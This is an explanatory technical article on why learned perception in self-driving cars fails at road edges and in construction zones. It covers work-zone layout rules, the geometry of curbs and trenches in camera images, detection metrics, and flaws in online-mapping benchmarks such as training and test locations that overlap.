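# How learned perception in self-driving cars fails at road edges and in construction zones

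## What a driving system has to perceive at a road edge and in a work zone

A self-driving car has to locate the edge of the surface it may drive on and detect when roadworks have changed the road's layout. It does both with learned perception, the part of a driving system in which trained neural networks turn sensor data into lanes, edges, objects and free space. Human drivers do this largely by habit, helped by long-standing conventions about paint, curbs and orange cones. The networks learn those conventions from examples, which are scarcest where the road departs from its usual form, such as along a crumbling rural edge or in a lane that a crew closed an hour ago. People find work zones hard too. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites federal figures of 891 deaths in US work zones in 2022, a count that covers all traffic and not just automated cars.

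### Kinds of road edge

A road edge can be a painted line, a physical obstacle or the place where the asphalt ends, and a short drive can include all three.

| Road edge | What marks it in a camera image | What hides or imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Painted edge line | A thin bright stripe running along the lane, white on the right-hand side in the US | Wear, snow, glare on wet asphalt, old lines, tar seams |
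| Curb | A narrow step, visible as a shadow or a change of tone | Parked cars, leaves, concrete of one colour on both sides |
| Barrier or guardrail | A long upright surface rising from the road | Shadows, gaps, a pale wall beside pale pavement |
| Change of surface | A ragged border between asphalt and grass, gravel or soil | Mud or snow across the border, a shoulder with the same paving as the lane |
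| Drop-off | Often no more than a dark line where the pavement ends | Darkness, a low viewing angle |

A painted line marks a legal edge that a car can physically cross, sometimes for good reason, whereas a drop-off is dangerous to cross and sometimes almost invisible. Paved shoulders are also difficult because the legal edge and the physical edge are several feet apart, and the asphalt between them is identical to the lane's. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2025) recommends that agencies wanting to accommodate these vehicles make edge lines at least 6 inches wide, though this helps only on roads that have edge lines.

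### A work zone, in the order a driver meets it

The US rules for work zones are in *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), the roadworks part of the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). A revision of the manual took effect on March 5, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), but the technical corrections in FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* do not change the work zone's areas, tapers or devices. Other countries use different colours and layouts.

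A work zone runs from the first warning sign, or the first flashing lights on a work vehicle, to the END ROAD WORK sign or the last traffic control device. Traffic control devices are the cones, drums, barriers, signs, arrow boards and temporary markings that show drivers the layout.

The advance warning area comes first and has black-on-orange signs. On a freeway with three of these signs, the recommended minimum spacing puts the first one a driver reaches 5,140 feet, or nearly a mile, before the taper. On a slow residential street, the only warning may be a single sign 100 feet ahead.

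Next is the taper, the slanting row of cones or drums that moves traffic out of a closed lane. Its minimum length *L*, in feet, depends on the width *W* of the closed strip in feet and the traffic speed *S* in miles per hour:

- at 45 mph or more, *L* = *W* × *S*
- at 40 mph or less, *L* = *W* × *S*² / 60

Closing a 12-foot lane at 65 mph therefore takes 780 feet of taper, which a car at that speed covers in about eight seconds. At 30 mph the same closure takes 180 feet. A taper that only shifts traffic sideways, with no merging, needs about half of *L*. The distance in feet between devices should not exceed the speed limit in mph, so the 780-foot taper needs at least thirteen drums. This arrangement is awkward for a perception system, which must recognize a dozen or so separate drums, with gaps wide enough to drive through, as a single line closing the lane.

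The taper leads into the work area, which FHWA calls the activity area. This includes the work space, the strip left open to traffic, and often an empty buffer between the two. Devices here can be twice as far apart as in the taper, or 130 feet at 65 mph. Fresh excavation or a pavement drop-off may lie just beyond them, so a row of plastic drums becomes the road edge for a few weeks.

The old lane markings may also still be there. For long-term work, FHWA tells crews to remove markings that no longer apply, and does not accept covering them with black paint. In shorter jobs, crews can leave the old lines and use other devices to emphasise the right path, and drivers are supposed to follow the cones and ignore the lines. TxDOT is particularly concerned about half-removed markings and scars in the pavement, because automated systems can misread them and position the car wrongly.

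Where traffic in both directions has to share one lane, a flagger may control it with an octagonal paddle that reads STOP on one face and SLOW on the other. The flagger also signals with the free arm, raising a palm to stop drivers or beckoning them to proceed.

The zone ends where traffic returns to its normal path. A short row of cones and an END ROAD WORK sign may mark this point, but FHWA makes both optional, and sometimes the only cue is that the cones along the zone stop.

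Some devices are much easier to see than others. Drums are at least 36 inches tall and 18 inches wide, with orange and white bands. Cones can be as short as 18 inches by day on slow roads, but must be at least 28 inches tall at night or on fast roads. Tubular markers, which are thin posts for tight spaces, can be only 2 inches wide. Barricades and vertical panels have diagonal stripes that slope down towards the side on which traffic should pass. A network that outputs only the label "barricade" omits that direction. Road crews also use arrow boards, which are panels of lamps that form an arrow. In moving operations such as line painting, an arrow board on a truck can replace the taper.

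### From sensors to steering

Cameras record colour, text and texture but do not measure distance directly. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, which shows the height of a curb but not the words on a sign. Radar measures distance and speed and works well in rain and fog, but it gives only a coarse outline of objects. Some cars carry all three sensors, while others rely mainly on cameras.

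A neural network takes in the sensor data as a large grid of numbers. It multiplies and adds these through many layers, using millions of adjustable values called weights, to produce a description of the scene. It might describe a cone by a box in the image, a category and a confidence between 0 and 1, and an edge by a curve. Sahu and colleagues represent lane and work-zone boundaries as third-order polynomials, in simple form *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² + *dx*³. Here *x* is the distance ahead of the car and *y* the distance to the side, so *a* places the edge beside the car, *b* gives its direction, and *c* and *d* describe how it bends.

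The network learns to recognise a drum from examples rather than a written rule. People outline and label drums in thousands of images, and a training program repeatedly compares the network's output with these labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result depends heavily on what the labelled images contained. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024), in *ROADWork Dataset*, a collection of labelled work-zone images from 18 US cities, found that barriers, panels and police cars look different from one city to the next. A network trained in one place can therefore face a distribution shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions of use, when the car crosses a county line. Engineers call a network brittle if its performance drops sharply after a small shift.

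The scene description goes to a planner, which chooses a path and a speed. A controller then turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. In many research systems for work zones, these stages are separate modules. One design that Sahu and colleagues describe switches explicitly between following the map, the lane and the work-zone boundary. Engineers can inspect such a system, but it works only if it picks the right mode. Alternatively, a single network can compute a path directly from sensor data.

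A stored map can supply lane positions where paint has worn away or is out of view, provided the car can locate itself precisely enough. In a work zone, the map can be wrong because it may not include closures. The planner then receives conflicting lane positions from the map and from perception, and some part of the system has to resolve the conflict.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

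How much a perception error matters depends on who is responsible for catching it. The usual vocabulary for this comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which the engineering standards body SAE International defines six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system handles steering or speed, a Level 2 system handles both, and at both levels the human does everything else, including watching the road. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task. A Level 3 system may prompt a human to take over and depends on a response, whereas a Level 4 system has to manage without one. A Level 5 system would work on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could handle.

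The driver assistance systems that matter here are Level 2 products, which SAE calls "partial driving automation"; it reserves "driver assistance" for Level 1. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. The levels exclude emergency braking and the kind of lane keeping that briefly nudges a car back, because these act only for a moment. The levels describe expected roles rather than actual behaviour, so SAE still considers a person who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control to be the driver.

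Systems below Level 5 generally have an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions their makers designed them for. A manufacturer can exclude work zones from that domain, but the system still has to detect a work zone in order to slow down, stop or hand over control before entering it.

### Precision, recall and average precision

Published detection results mostly rely on two ratios, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a network's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real items that it reports. For example, if test images contain five cones and a network reports six, finding four of the real cones and making two false reports, its precision is four sixths and its recall is four fifths.

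| Report | Confidence | Real cone? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.80 | no | 67% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.50 | no | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 0.40 | yes | 67% | 80% |

Accepting only detections with a confidence of 0.90 or more gives perfect precision but misses three of five cones. Accepting every detection finds four of the five but also reports two cones that aren't there. When Ghosh and colleagues searched video for work zones, they used a low confidence threshold of 25 percent, which gave high recall and low precision, and sorted the results by hand. A moving car has no one to check its detections, and false ones can make it brake unnecessarily.

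Average precision (AP) condenses the whole table into one score from 0 to 100. The basic form adds up the precision at each correct report, counting a missed item as zero, and divides by the number of real items. Here that gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5, or an AP of 68. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the human-drawn one sufficiently. Many benchmarks average the score over several overlap thresholds and all categories, so an AP of 30 does not mean that the network finds 30 percent of the cones. AP also does not account for consequences, so missing a cone in the car's lane lowers the score as much as missing one on the far side of the road.

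### Five places where a failure can arise

When a car drives through a row of drums into a closed lane, the fault can lie in any of five stages of the driving system.

1. *Not sensed.* The sensors captured no usable trace of the drums. Distance alone can do this to smaller devices. FHWA gives a stopping sight distance of 645 feet at 65 mph. The front camera behind the real-world images of Sahu and colleagues spreads 1,024 pixels over about 25 degrees, and at 645 feet a 2-inch tubular marker would be roughly half a pixel wide in it. Lamps on an arrow board can also flicker out of step with the camera's shutter, so that a lit arrow comes out dark.

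2. *Not recognised.* The drums are in the data, but the network reports nothing, reports them as something else, or gives them a confidence too low to count. This is the failure that recall and AP measure.

3. *Not related to its surroundings.* The network finds every drum, yet the system never joins them into a line that closes the lane. The opposite error belongs here too. A cone in a parking lot, Ghosh and colleagues point out, does not make an active work zone. Sahu and colleagues describe grouping methods that merge devices on opposite sides of the road into one boundary and so report an open lane as blocked.

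4. *Given too low a priority.* The system has worked out the line of drums correctly, but an old lane marking or the stored map outweighs it.

5. *Not acted on or announced.* The closure reaches the planner with its proper weight, and the car still brakes too late or steers too little. In a driver assistance system this also covers silence: the car cannot handle the closure, and the driver gets no warning, or gets one with no time left to use it.

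All five failures look the same from the roadside, because a witness or a crash report shows only where the car went. Telling them apart requires recorded sensor data and the network's output at each moment, or at least the dashboard display of what the car had detected. Even with those records, an early failure hides later ones. If the drums never appeared in the network's output, there is no way to tell whether the planner would have responded to them correctly. A single network that runs from sensors to path may not have separate outputs for recognition, relation and priority.

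## Finding the edge of the road

The painted edge line and the physical edge of the road are separate targets for a detector. *Structured Hough Voting for Vision-based Highway Border Detection* (2014) describes a method for detecting both the outermost solid marking on a highway and the guardrail or concrete barrier beyond it. The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) adds drivable space, the area a car can enter at a given moment. A network that detects painted lines very well may have no output for where the asphalt ends.

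### How a network outputs an edge

The most direct method is to label pixels. The network gives each pixel a score for every category, such as road, lane line, curb or grass, and keeps the category with the highest score. This produces a mask the size of the image, in which the edge is either the thin strip of lane-line pixels or the border of the road area. Other software must then join the pixels into a line and convert it to metres. Without paint, the mask has no lane-line pixels or only scattered fragments, but the road area still has a border if the asphalt and the verge look different. Zhao and colleagues note that masks keep fine detail but change with the camera's viewpoint and do not record which fragments belong together.

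Many lane detectors skip the mask and output lane curves. *GLane3D* (2025) describes several ways to do this. Some networks start from preset lines, called anchors, and calculate how far to shift each one. Others pick the position in each row of the image that is most likely to hold a line. Others find separate points and group them into lanes. Curve-fitting networks output the coefficients of an equation, such as the third-order polynomial used by Sahu and colleagues.

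Each variant has a weakness. According to *PoseDriver* (2026), preset anchors handle Y-shaped lanes poorly, and point-based methods have trouble connecting points when something hides part of the line. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024), another survey, reports that curve fitting still performs suboptimally because the coefficients are hard to learn. In a cubic curve, small coefficient errors grow quickly with distance, which helps explain the difficulty. An error of 0.00001 in the coefficient *d* moves the edge by 1 cm at 10 m but by 1.25 m at 50 m.

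A smooth curve helps bridge a few metres of worn paint. On a road with no paint, a lane-curve network should output nothing, but it may still place a line where its training images usually had one. It can also smooth away a real corner, such as where a curb turns into a side street.

A planner uses a top-down view measured in metres, so many newer networks predict boundaries directly in that view. They extract features from one or more camera images, project them onto a flat grid around the car, and output each boundary as a chain of points. Where there are no painted lines, the network can output the curb or the end of the asphalt, but only if people marked such boundaries in its training data.

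The projection is sensitive to small errors in the camera's angle. In its simplest form, it assumes a flat road. With a camera 1.4 m above the road, a point 50 m ahead is only 1.6 degrees below the horizon. If the nose of the car dips by half a degree under braking and the software does not correct for it, the point moves to 73 m ahead on the grid, and a road edge at that point moves from 2 m to 2.9 m to the right of the car.

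Free-space methods divide the ground into cells and estimate whether each cell is free or occupied. They take the edge of the road to be where the free cells stop and don't look for a line, so missing paint makes little difference. However, they can classify a flat gravel shoulder or a mown verge as free because nothing stands on it.

Cells without data are a harder problem. The car may stop for every patch of road behind a parked van if the planner treats these cells as blocked, but it may drive into a ditch if the planner treats them as free. Hidden areas, temporary changes and weak boundaries, which Zhao and colleagues list as the main sources of ambiguity in these grids, are all common in work zones.

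### The size of a curb and a trench in an image

Much of the difficulty is geometric. Take a camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a horizontal view of 60 degrees. Its focal length in pixels, *f*, which converts sizes in the world to sizes in the image, is

*f* = (1920 / 2) / tan 30° ≈ 1,660 pixels

An upright object of height *h* at distance *Z* appears *f* × *h* / *Z* pixels tall, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *f* = 1,660, a 15 cm curb at 50 m is 1,660 × 0.15 / 50, or about 5 pixels tall.

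A hole in the road is much harder to see. A point on a flat road at distance *Z* appears *f* × *H* / *Z* rows below the horizon, where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *H* is the height of the camera. If the camera is 1.4 m high, the near lip of a trench 50 m away is about 46.5 rows below the horizon. If the trench is 1 m long in the direction of travel, its far lip is 51 m away and about 45.6 rows below the horizon. The trench therefore covers only about one row of pixels, even if it crosses the entire lane.

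| Distance | Height of a 15 cm curb | Rows covered by a 1 m trench | Time to reach it at 30 mph | Time to reach it at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2.5 pixels | 0.2 | 7.5 s | 3.4 s |
| 50 m | 5 pixels | 0.9 | 3.7 s | 1.7 s |
| 20 m | 12.5 pixels | 5.5 | 1.5 s | 0.7 s |

Halving the distance doubles the curb's height in the image but roughly quadruples the trench's height. A trench therefore stays nearly invisible for most of the approach and then grows quickly. At FHWA's stopping sight distance for 65 mph, about 197 m, the curb is little more than one pixel high and the trench is about a seventeenth of a pixel high.

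The single row at 50 m also contains almost no information about depth. A line of sight that just clears the near lip falls only 2.8 cm before it reaches the far wall, so the camera records only the top 3 cm of that wall. A shallow groove therefore looks much the same as a trench deep enough for a wheel to drop into. Roboticists call such hazards negative obstacles. *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (2020) notes that they cover so few pixels that the detection range is often shorter than a vehicle's stopping distance.

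Lidar helps with curbs because, as *GHySSeg* (2026) explains, software can locate their small but sharp rise from geometry alone. But a conventional spinning lidar's beams trace widely spaced rings on the road. For example, with beams 0.4 degrees apart on a sensor 1.8 m high, neighbouring rings are roughly 10 m apart at a distance of 50 m. *GHySSeg* finds that these rings resolve a low curb only close to the sensor, and uses a denser solid-state lidar to detect curbs farther ahead.

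A drop-off is difficult for lidar too, because the vertical face points away from the sensor. *Automatic Navigation Map Generation for Mobile Robots in Urban Environments* (2024) describes the result as a shadowed area with no measurements. Its software fills the gap with artificial points to make the jump in height detectable. A parked car also leaves a gap behind it, so missing data alone does not prove there is a drop-off.

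### What hides an edge or imitates one

Even a large edge is hard to find if both sides look alike. Suppose asphalt averages 110 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 and the gravel beside it averages 120, while individual stones and patches vary by 15 either way. No single pixel then shows which side of the edge it is on. The network has to compare the texture of larger areas, and at 50 m there are few pixels to compare. Dust and loose stones on the asphalt blur the border further.

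Shadows cause the opposite problem by creating sharp borders where the road has none. A lamp post or fence can cast a long, straight, dark stripe along the lane. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gaps in a railing can be more deceptive, because they let through bright stripes of light that resemble white paint.

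Like lane lines, tar seams, cracks and tire marks are long and thin and often run in the direction of travel. *Vision-Based Robust Lane Detection and Tracking under Different Challenging Environmental Conditions* (2022) lists cracks, tree shadows and guardrails among the features that its lane detector has to filter out. A wet tar seam under a low sun can be brighter than worn paint. Leftover markings are even harder to filter out because they have the same shape and colour as lane lines that still apply.

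Direct sun can push pixels to their maximum value, which erases any difference between paint and pavement in that part of the image. Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022), in *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, cite earlier work that found false-positive rates of up to 16 percent in vision algorithms under sun glare. They also cite overall lane-tracking failure rates approaching 10 percent, though it was unclear how much glare contributed to these.

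Snow can hide all of a road's painted markings at once. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) introduced 80,000 simulated images of German rural roads, in summer and under three levels of snow. Two neural networks that label each pixel placed 92 percent of line points within 5 pixels of the correct position in summer. When trained without snowy images, both placed only 4 percent that accurately on fully snow-covered roads.

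A third network, which picks a position row by row, fell only from 82 to 62 percent accuracy in the image, but from 82 to 14 percent in three dimensions. It may have placed lines where roads in its training images usually had them, which would be close enough in the image but too far off on the ground.

Training on snowy images raised the image accuracy of the two pixel-labelling networks to about 85 percent on fully snow-covered roads without roadside posts, but their accuracy in three dimensions was still below 20 percent. Gamerdinger and colleagues got better positions from the posts that line German rural roads. These stand 0.5 m outside the edge line, and each lane is 3.5 m wide, so a road with posts 8 m apart across it has (8 − 1) / 3.5 = 2 lanes. After training on snow, two camera-based post detectors reached 73 and 74 percent accuracy in three dimensions on fully covered roads, compared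 with 28 and 29 percent for the pixel-labelling networks on the same roads. The method depends on a standard layout, and extending the curve more than 10 m past the last post caused significant errors.

Some errors begin before training, when people decide what to label. Two people who trace opposite sides of a 6-inch edge line disagree by 15 cm, and on a crumbling verge they may disagree by much more. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found lane labels that continue across hidden and even unpainted stretches, labels that stop short of the far end of the road, and labels that change between neighbouring video frames. A network that learns from labels that continue across these stretches is trained to infer unseen lines, which would count as false detections under a rule that allows only visible paint.

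Better guidelines for labellers would remove some of this noise. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) traces boundary errors and disagreements between labellers partly to vague or changing guidelines. Cost also limits how often companies can review the labels.

### How edge errors show in the car's behaviour

These causes lead to four basic errors, with different effects on the road.

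| Error | What the network outputs | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed edge | Nothing where an edge exists | Drift towards the verge, follow the opposite edge, or return steering to the driver |
| False edge | An edge across or along open road | Swerve, squeeze to one side, or brake for no visible reason |
| Misplaced edge | A real edge in the wrong position | Drive steadily too close to one side, or weave if the position jumps between frames |
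| Late edge | A correct edge, but only at short range | Brake hard, steer sharply, or cross the edge before it can respond |

A network can miss a real edge and report a false one at the same time. If it follows a tar seam 40 cm inside a worn edge line, it has made both errors, but to a passenger the car only seems to be driving off-centre. A missed edge may have no visible effect while the other side of the lane is clearly marked, because software that assumes a constant lane width can estimate the position of the missing edge from the visible one. Where the lane widens at an exit, that estimate is wrong and the car can drift towards the ramp.

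Late detection of a road edge is easy to overlook in tests on single images, since the network eventually gives the right answer. If the network first detects a curb 20 m ahead, the detection is correct, but a car at 65 mph covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, which leaves almost no time to steer.

### Tests with natural illusions

LanEvil++, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, is the fullest test of shadows, seams and glare in these sources. They built 94 road scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and added 14 types of natural illusion at five levels of severity. Each type has a matching scene without the illusion, so a drop in score comes from the illusion rather than a harder road. The benchmark excludes deliberately altered markings, which can also mislead lane detectors.

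Seven lane detectors trained on 40,000 clean simulated images, and the test set contained another 50,292. Accuracy is the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the correct position. The F1-score combines precision and recall for whole lanes. A lane counts as found only if more than 85 percent of its points are correct. The table gives the average drop across the seven detectors, in percentage points.

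| Illusion | What it includes | Drop in accuracy | Drop in F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tire marks, guardrails | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic obstruction | Vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | Shadows of streetlights, fences, railings, wires | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | Sun, streetlights, other vehicles | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| All images | | 5.3 | 10.5 |

Shadows reduced accuracy the most, and Zhang and colleagues name them the most harmful illusion, but reflections reduced the F1-score slightly more. The averages also don't show how steeply the losses rose with severity. The mildest illusions reduced accuracy by 2.5 points and the F1-score by 6.9, while the most severe reduced them by 19.1 and 33.9. An earlier version of the benchmark, *LanEvil* (2024), found nearly the same average drops, 5.4 points in accuracy and 10.7 in F1-score.

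The 20-pixel tolerance is generous for distant points. The simulated camera has a 90-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide, so its focal length is 640 pixels. Twenty pixels therefore cover 31 cm at a distance of 10 m, but 1.56 m at 50 m, which is nearly half a lane. A detector can lose little accuracy even if the distant part of its detected edge shifts into the next lane, so the scores probably understate errors in edge position at long range.

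To see whether such errors affect steering, Zhang and colleagues connected the simulator to OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system used on real cars. They ran eight scenes five times each, with a speed limit of 45 mph, and counted a failure when the car moved more than 28.5 cm sideways within 2.5 seconds. In the road-damage scenes, 92 percent of frames met this criterion, and in one scene the car followed tire marks into a wall. Road damage had lowered the lane detectors' average scores less than any other category, so a small drop in detection scores does not guarantee a small effect on steering. The runs began only 5 to 10 m before the illusion, so the system had little clean road on which to settle.

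A second driving system in the simulator, LMDrive, uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. By the same measure, it failed 77.5 percent of the time with illusions, compared with a baseline of 11.25 percent without them.

The physical trials were much smaller. A toy-sized robot with one of the lane detectors drove four tabletop routes ten times each, at 0.2 metres per second. It completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with artificial shadows or patches of damaged surface. A larger model vehicle, which used vision-language models, completed 23 runs without illusions and 4 with them. The effect is far too large to be chance, but the first robot could only turn left, turn right or go straight, choosing once every half second. A full-sized car has finer control and can average its detections over many frames, so these failure rates are a poor guide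 to how often one would leave its lane.

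## Scoring road-edge detection on benchmark data

Benchmarks let researchers compare networks on the same labelled recordings. Most recent benchmarks for road edges score the top-down networks described above. Researchers call this task online mapping, because the network draws a small map of the road while the car is moving, and they call the road edge a road boundary. Most of this work uses two datasets: nuScenes, which contains 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2, which contains 1,000 in six US cities.

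Papers usually lead with mean average precision (mAP), the mean of the average precision (AP) scores for road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. The boundary AP can differ from this mean by ten points or more, so an assessor should look for it separately.

### Average precision for lines

Unlike the boxes drawn around objects, lines have no area to overlap, so benchmarks match them by distance instead, usually the Chamfer distance. As *MGMap* (2024) describes it, software samples points along the predicted line, measures how far each is from the nearest point of the true line, and takes the average:

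*D* = (1/*n*) × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of sampled points and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are their distances from the true line. A predicted boundary is correct if *D* is below a threshold. Most benchmarks calculate AP at thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m and average the three results.

Suppose the test images contain four road boundaries and a network reports five:

| Report | Confidence | Distance *D* | Correct at 0.5 m? | Correct at 1.0 m? | Correct at 1.5 m? |
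|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.3 m | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.8 m | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.3 m | no | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6.0 m | no | no | no |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.4 m | yes | yes | yes |

Calculated as before, the AP at each threshold is:

- at 0.5 m, (1/1 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.35
- at 1.0 m, (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.65
- at 1.5 m, (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 + 4/5) / 4 = 0.95

The published score would be the average, 65. This network found all four boundaries but placed only two within half a metre. A network that found two thirds of all boundaries, placed each within 10 cm and had no false detections would score about the same.

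The formula also varies between papers. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) squares the distances and adds a second average, measured from the true line to the predicted one. Under the first formula, a predicted line parallel to the true edge and 0.9 m away has a distance of 0.9 and passes at two of the three thresholds. Under the second, it has a distance of 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 and fails at all three. Without the second average, a predicted 5 m fragment of a 30 m curb would have a distance of almost zero.

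### How a correct boundary can be unsafe

A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side. If the network places the right-hand road edge 0.9 m too far out and the planner keeps its usual distance from that edge, the right wheels run along the real edge. The benchmark still counts the boundary as correct at the 1.0 m and 1.5 m thresholds. An error of 1.4 m would put the car half a metre over the edge and still pass at the 1.5 m threshold.

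Averaging the distance along the line can hide larger errors. If a predicted boundary follows the true one exactly for 25 m, then runs 2.4 m to the side for the last 5 m, the average distance is 2.4 × 5/30 = 0.4 m, which passes even the strictest threshold. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (2026) also points out that the Chamfer distance ignores the order of the points, so it is a poor check on the line's shape. The paper proposes a measure based on the Fréchet distance, which follows both lines from start to finish and depends on the largest gap between them, 2.4 m in this example. *Beyond Chamfer Distance* (2026) proposes another measure that takes order into account.

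An error's position relative to the car doesn't affect the score either, as *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) notes. The usual scored area extends 30 m ahead of the car, 30 m behind it and 15 m to each side. Misplacing a curb beside the front wheel therefore lowers the score no more than misplacing one the car has already passed. The paper's alternative measures the distance separately in rings around the car.

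Thirty metres is also a short range for driving, less than a sixth of FHWA's stopping sight distance at 65 mph. *StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the range to 50 m in front and behind, but loosened the thresholds to 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m. Even with the looser thresholds, its boundary AP on Argoverse 2 fell from 61.4 to 48.6.

### Training and test places that overlap

The standard training and test splits of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 share some locations. Because curbs don't move, a network can recognise a corner from its buildings and output the curb position it learned in training without detecting the curb. The splits still test the detection of moving objects fairly, because different cars pass the same corner on different days.

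Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, found that 79 percent of the validation samples and 86 percent of the test samples in nuScenes lay within 5 m of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45 and 42 percent. The researchers then split both datasets by location, which reduced this overlap to about 1 percent in nuScenes and zero in Argoverse 2, and retrained the networks. The mAP of MapTRv2, the best camera-based network on nuScenes in their comparison, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2.

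Two other findings point to memorised places rather than to new places being harder. A network trained on the original division drew a side road that was hidden in every camera image. Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, which raised its mAP by up to 24.9 points on the original division but by no more than 0.7 when training and test places were separate.

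Scores fell less for road boundaries than for painted markings. For one version of MapTR, an older network, AP on nuScenes fell from 52.6 to 26.7 for boundaries and from 51.0 to 16.0 for lane dividers.

Yuan and colleagues found the same problem independently and used different separated divisions. On nuScenes, their network, StreamMapNet, dropped from 62.9 mAP on the original division to 33.9 on the separated one. About 11 percent of the validation area in their division still overlaps with the training area, because they count everything within 30 m of the car. Two scores from "separated" data may therefore not be comparable.

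In *MapLightning*, Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) made a more consistent comparison by retraining earlier networks on Lilja and colleagues' data split and testing them alongside their own. The table gives boundary AP up to 30 m ahead and behind.

| Network | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 26.7 | 47.5 |
| StreamMapNet | 29.5 | 50.0 |
| AugMapNet | 29.9 | 50.4 |
| MapTRv2 | 32.6 | 51.3 |
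| DAMap | 35.9 | 49.2 |
| MapLightning | 36.7 | 57.9 |

The best boundary score has risen by about ten points on each dataset in the four years since MapTR appeared in 2022. On nuScenes, most of that gain came before MapLightning, which beat DAMap by less than a point.

Testing on separate places within a city is easier than testing on cities left out of training. When Lilja and colleagues held out whole cities in Argoverse 2, MapTRv2's average precision on road boundaries ranged from 41.9 to 50.9, depending on which cities they held out.

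New papers still report much higher scores. *Polymap* (2025) observes that most methods continue to use the original nuScenes division. *ReSMap* (2026), which adds satellite images to the camera input, reaches 84.9 mAP on that division. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which adds aerial images, reaches 84.4 mAP on the original division and 54.7 on a separated one.

Aerial images help in unfamiliar places, but a photograph taken before roadworks began shows the old edge. Stored data can also worsen the overlap problem. *SDTagNet* (2025) found that adding ordinary navigation maps increased the networks' reliance on memorised places when the training and test data covered some of the same places.

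### Road images without painted lines

CULane, a dataset of camera images for lane detection, has a "no line" test category for roads without visible paint. Annotators still labelled lanes in these images, inferring their positions from the surroundings. A "no line" score therefore measures how well a network reproduces these inferred lanes, and a network could score well without detecting where the asphalt ends.

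Headline results combine the "no line" category with easier ones. *DiffusionLane* (2025) reports a record F1-score of 81.32 percent for the whole CULane test set, but it is hard to tell from that score how well the detector handles unpainted roads. For example, a detector that scored 85 on nine tenths of the images and 50 on the rest would score roughly 81.5 overall. The 50 would be the relevant number for a car meant to drive on rural roads, so an assessor should ask for the "no line" result.

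### Contact with the road boundary

Another approach is to score the path a system plans. Early benchmarks compared this path with the one a human driver took and counted collisions with other road users, but neither measure directly penalises leaving the road.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added a curb collision rate, the share of planned paths on which the car touches a road boundary. Their software draws the labelled boundaries on a grid of 10 cm cells and checks the car's position every half second, for up to three seconds. The table averages the nuScenes results for one, two and three seconds.

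| Planner | Average distance from the human path | Paths touching a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| Network without cameras | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| UniAD, with cameras and the car's motion data | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| Simple camera network | 0.55 m | 4.3% |
| Simple camera network that also learns a map | 0.96 m | 2.6% |

The network without cameras uses only the car's own motion and a driving command, such as "turn left". Its planned paths are closest to the human driver's, but they touch boundaries nearly twice as often as those of UniAD, which has the lowest contact rate in the comparison. Training the simple camera network to draw a map cuts its boundary contacts by more than a third but moves its planned paths farther from the human driver's.

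UniAD has an optional final step that adjusts the planned path to avoid other road users. In a version of UniAD with less access to motion data, this step reduced the collision rate from 0.62 to 0.51 percent but raised the rate of road-boundary contact from 1.7 to 7.8 percent.

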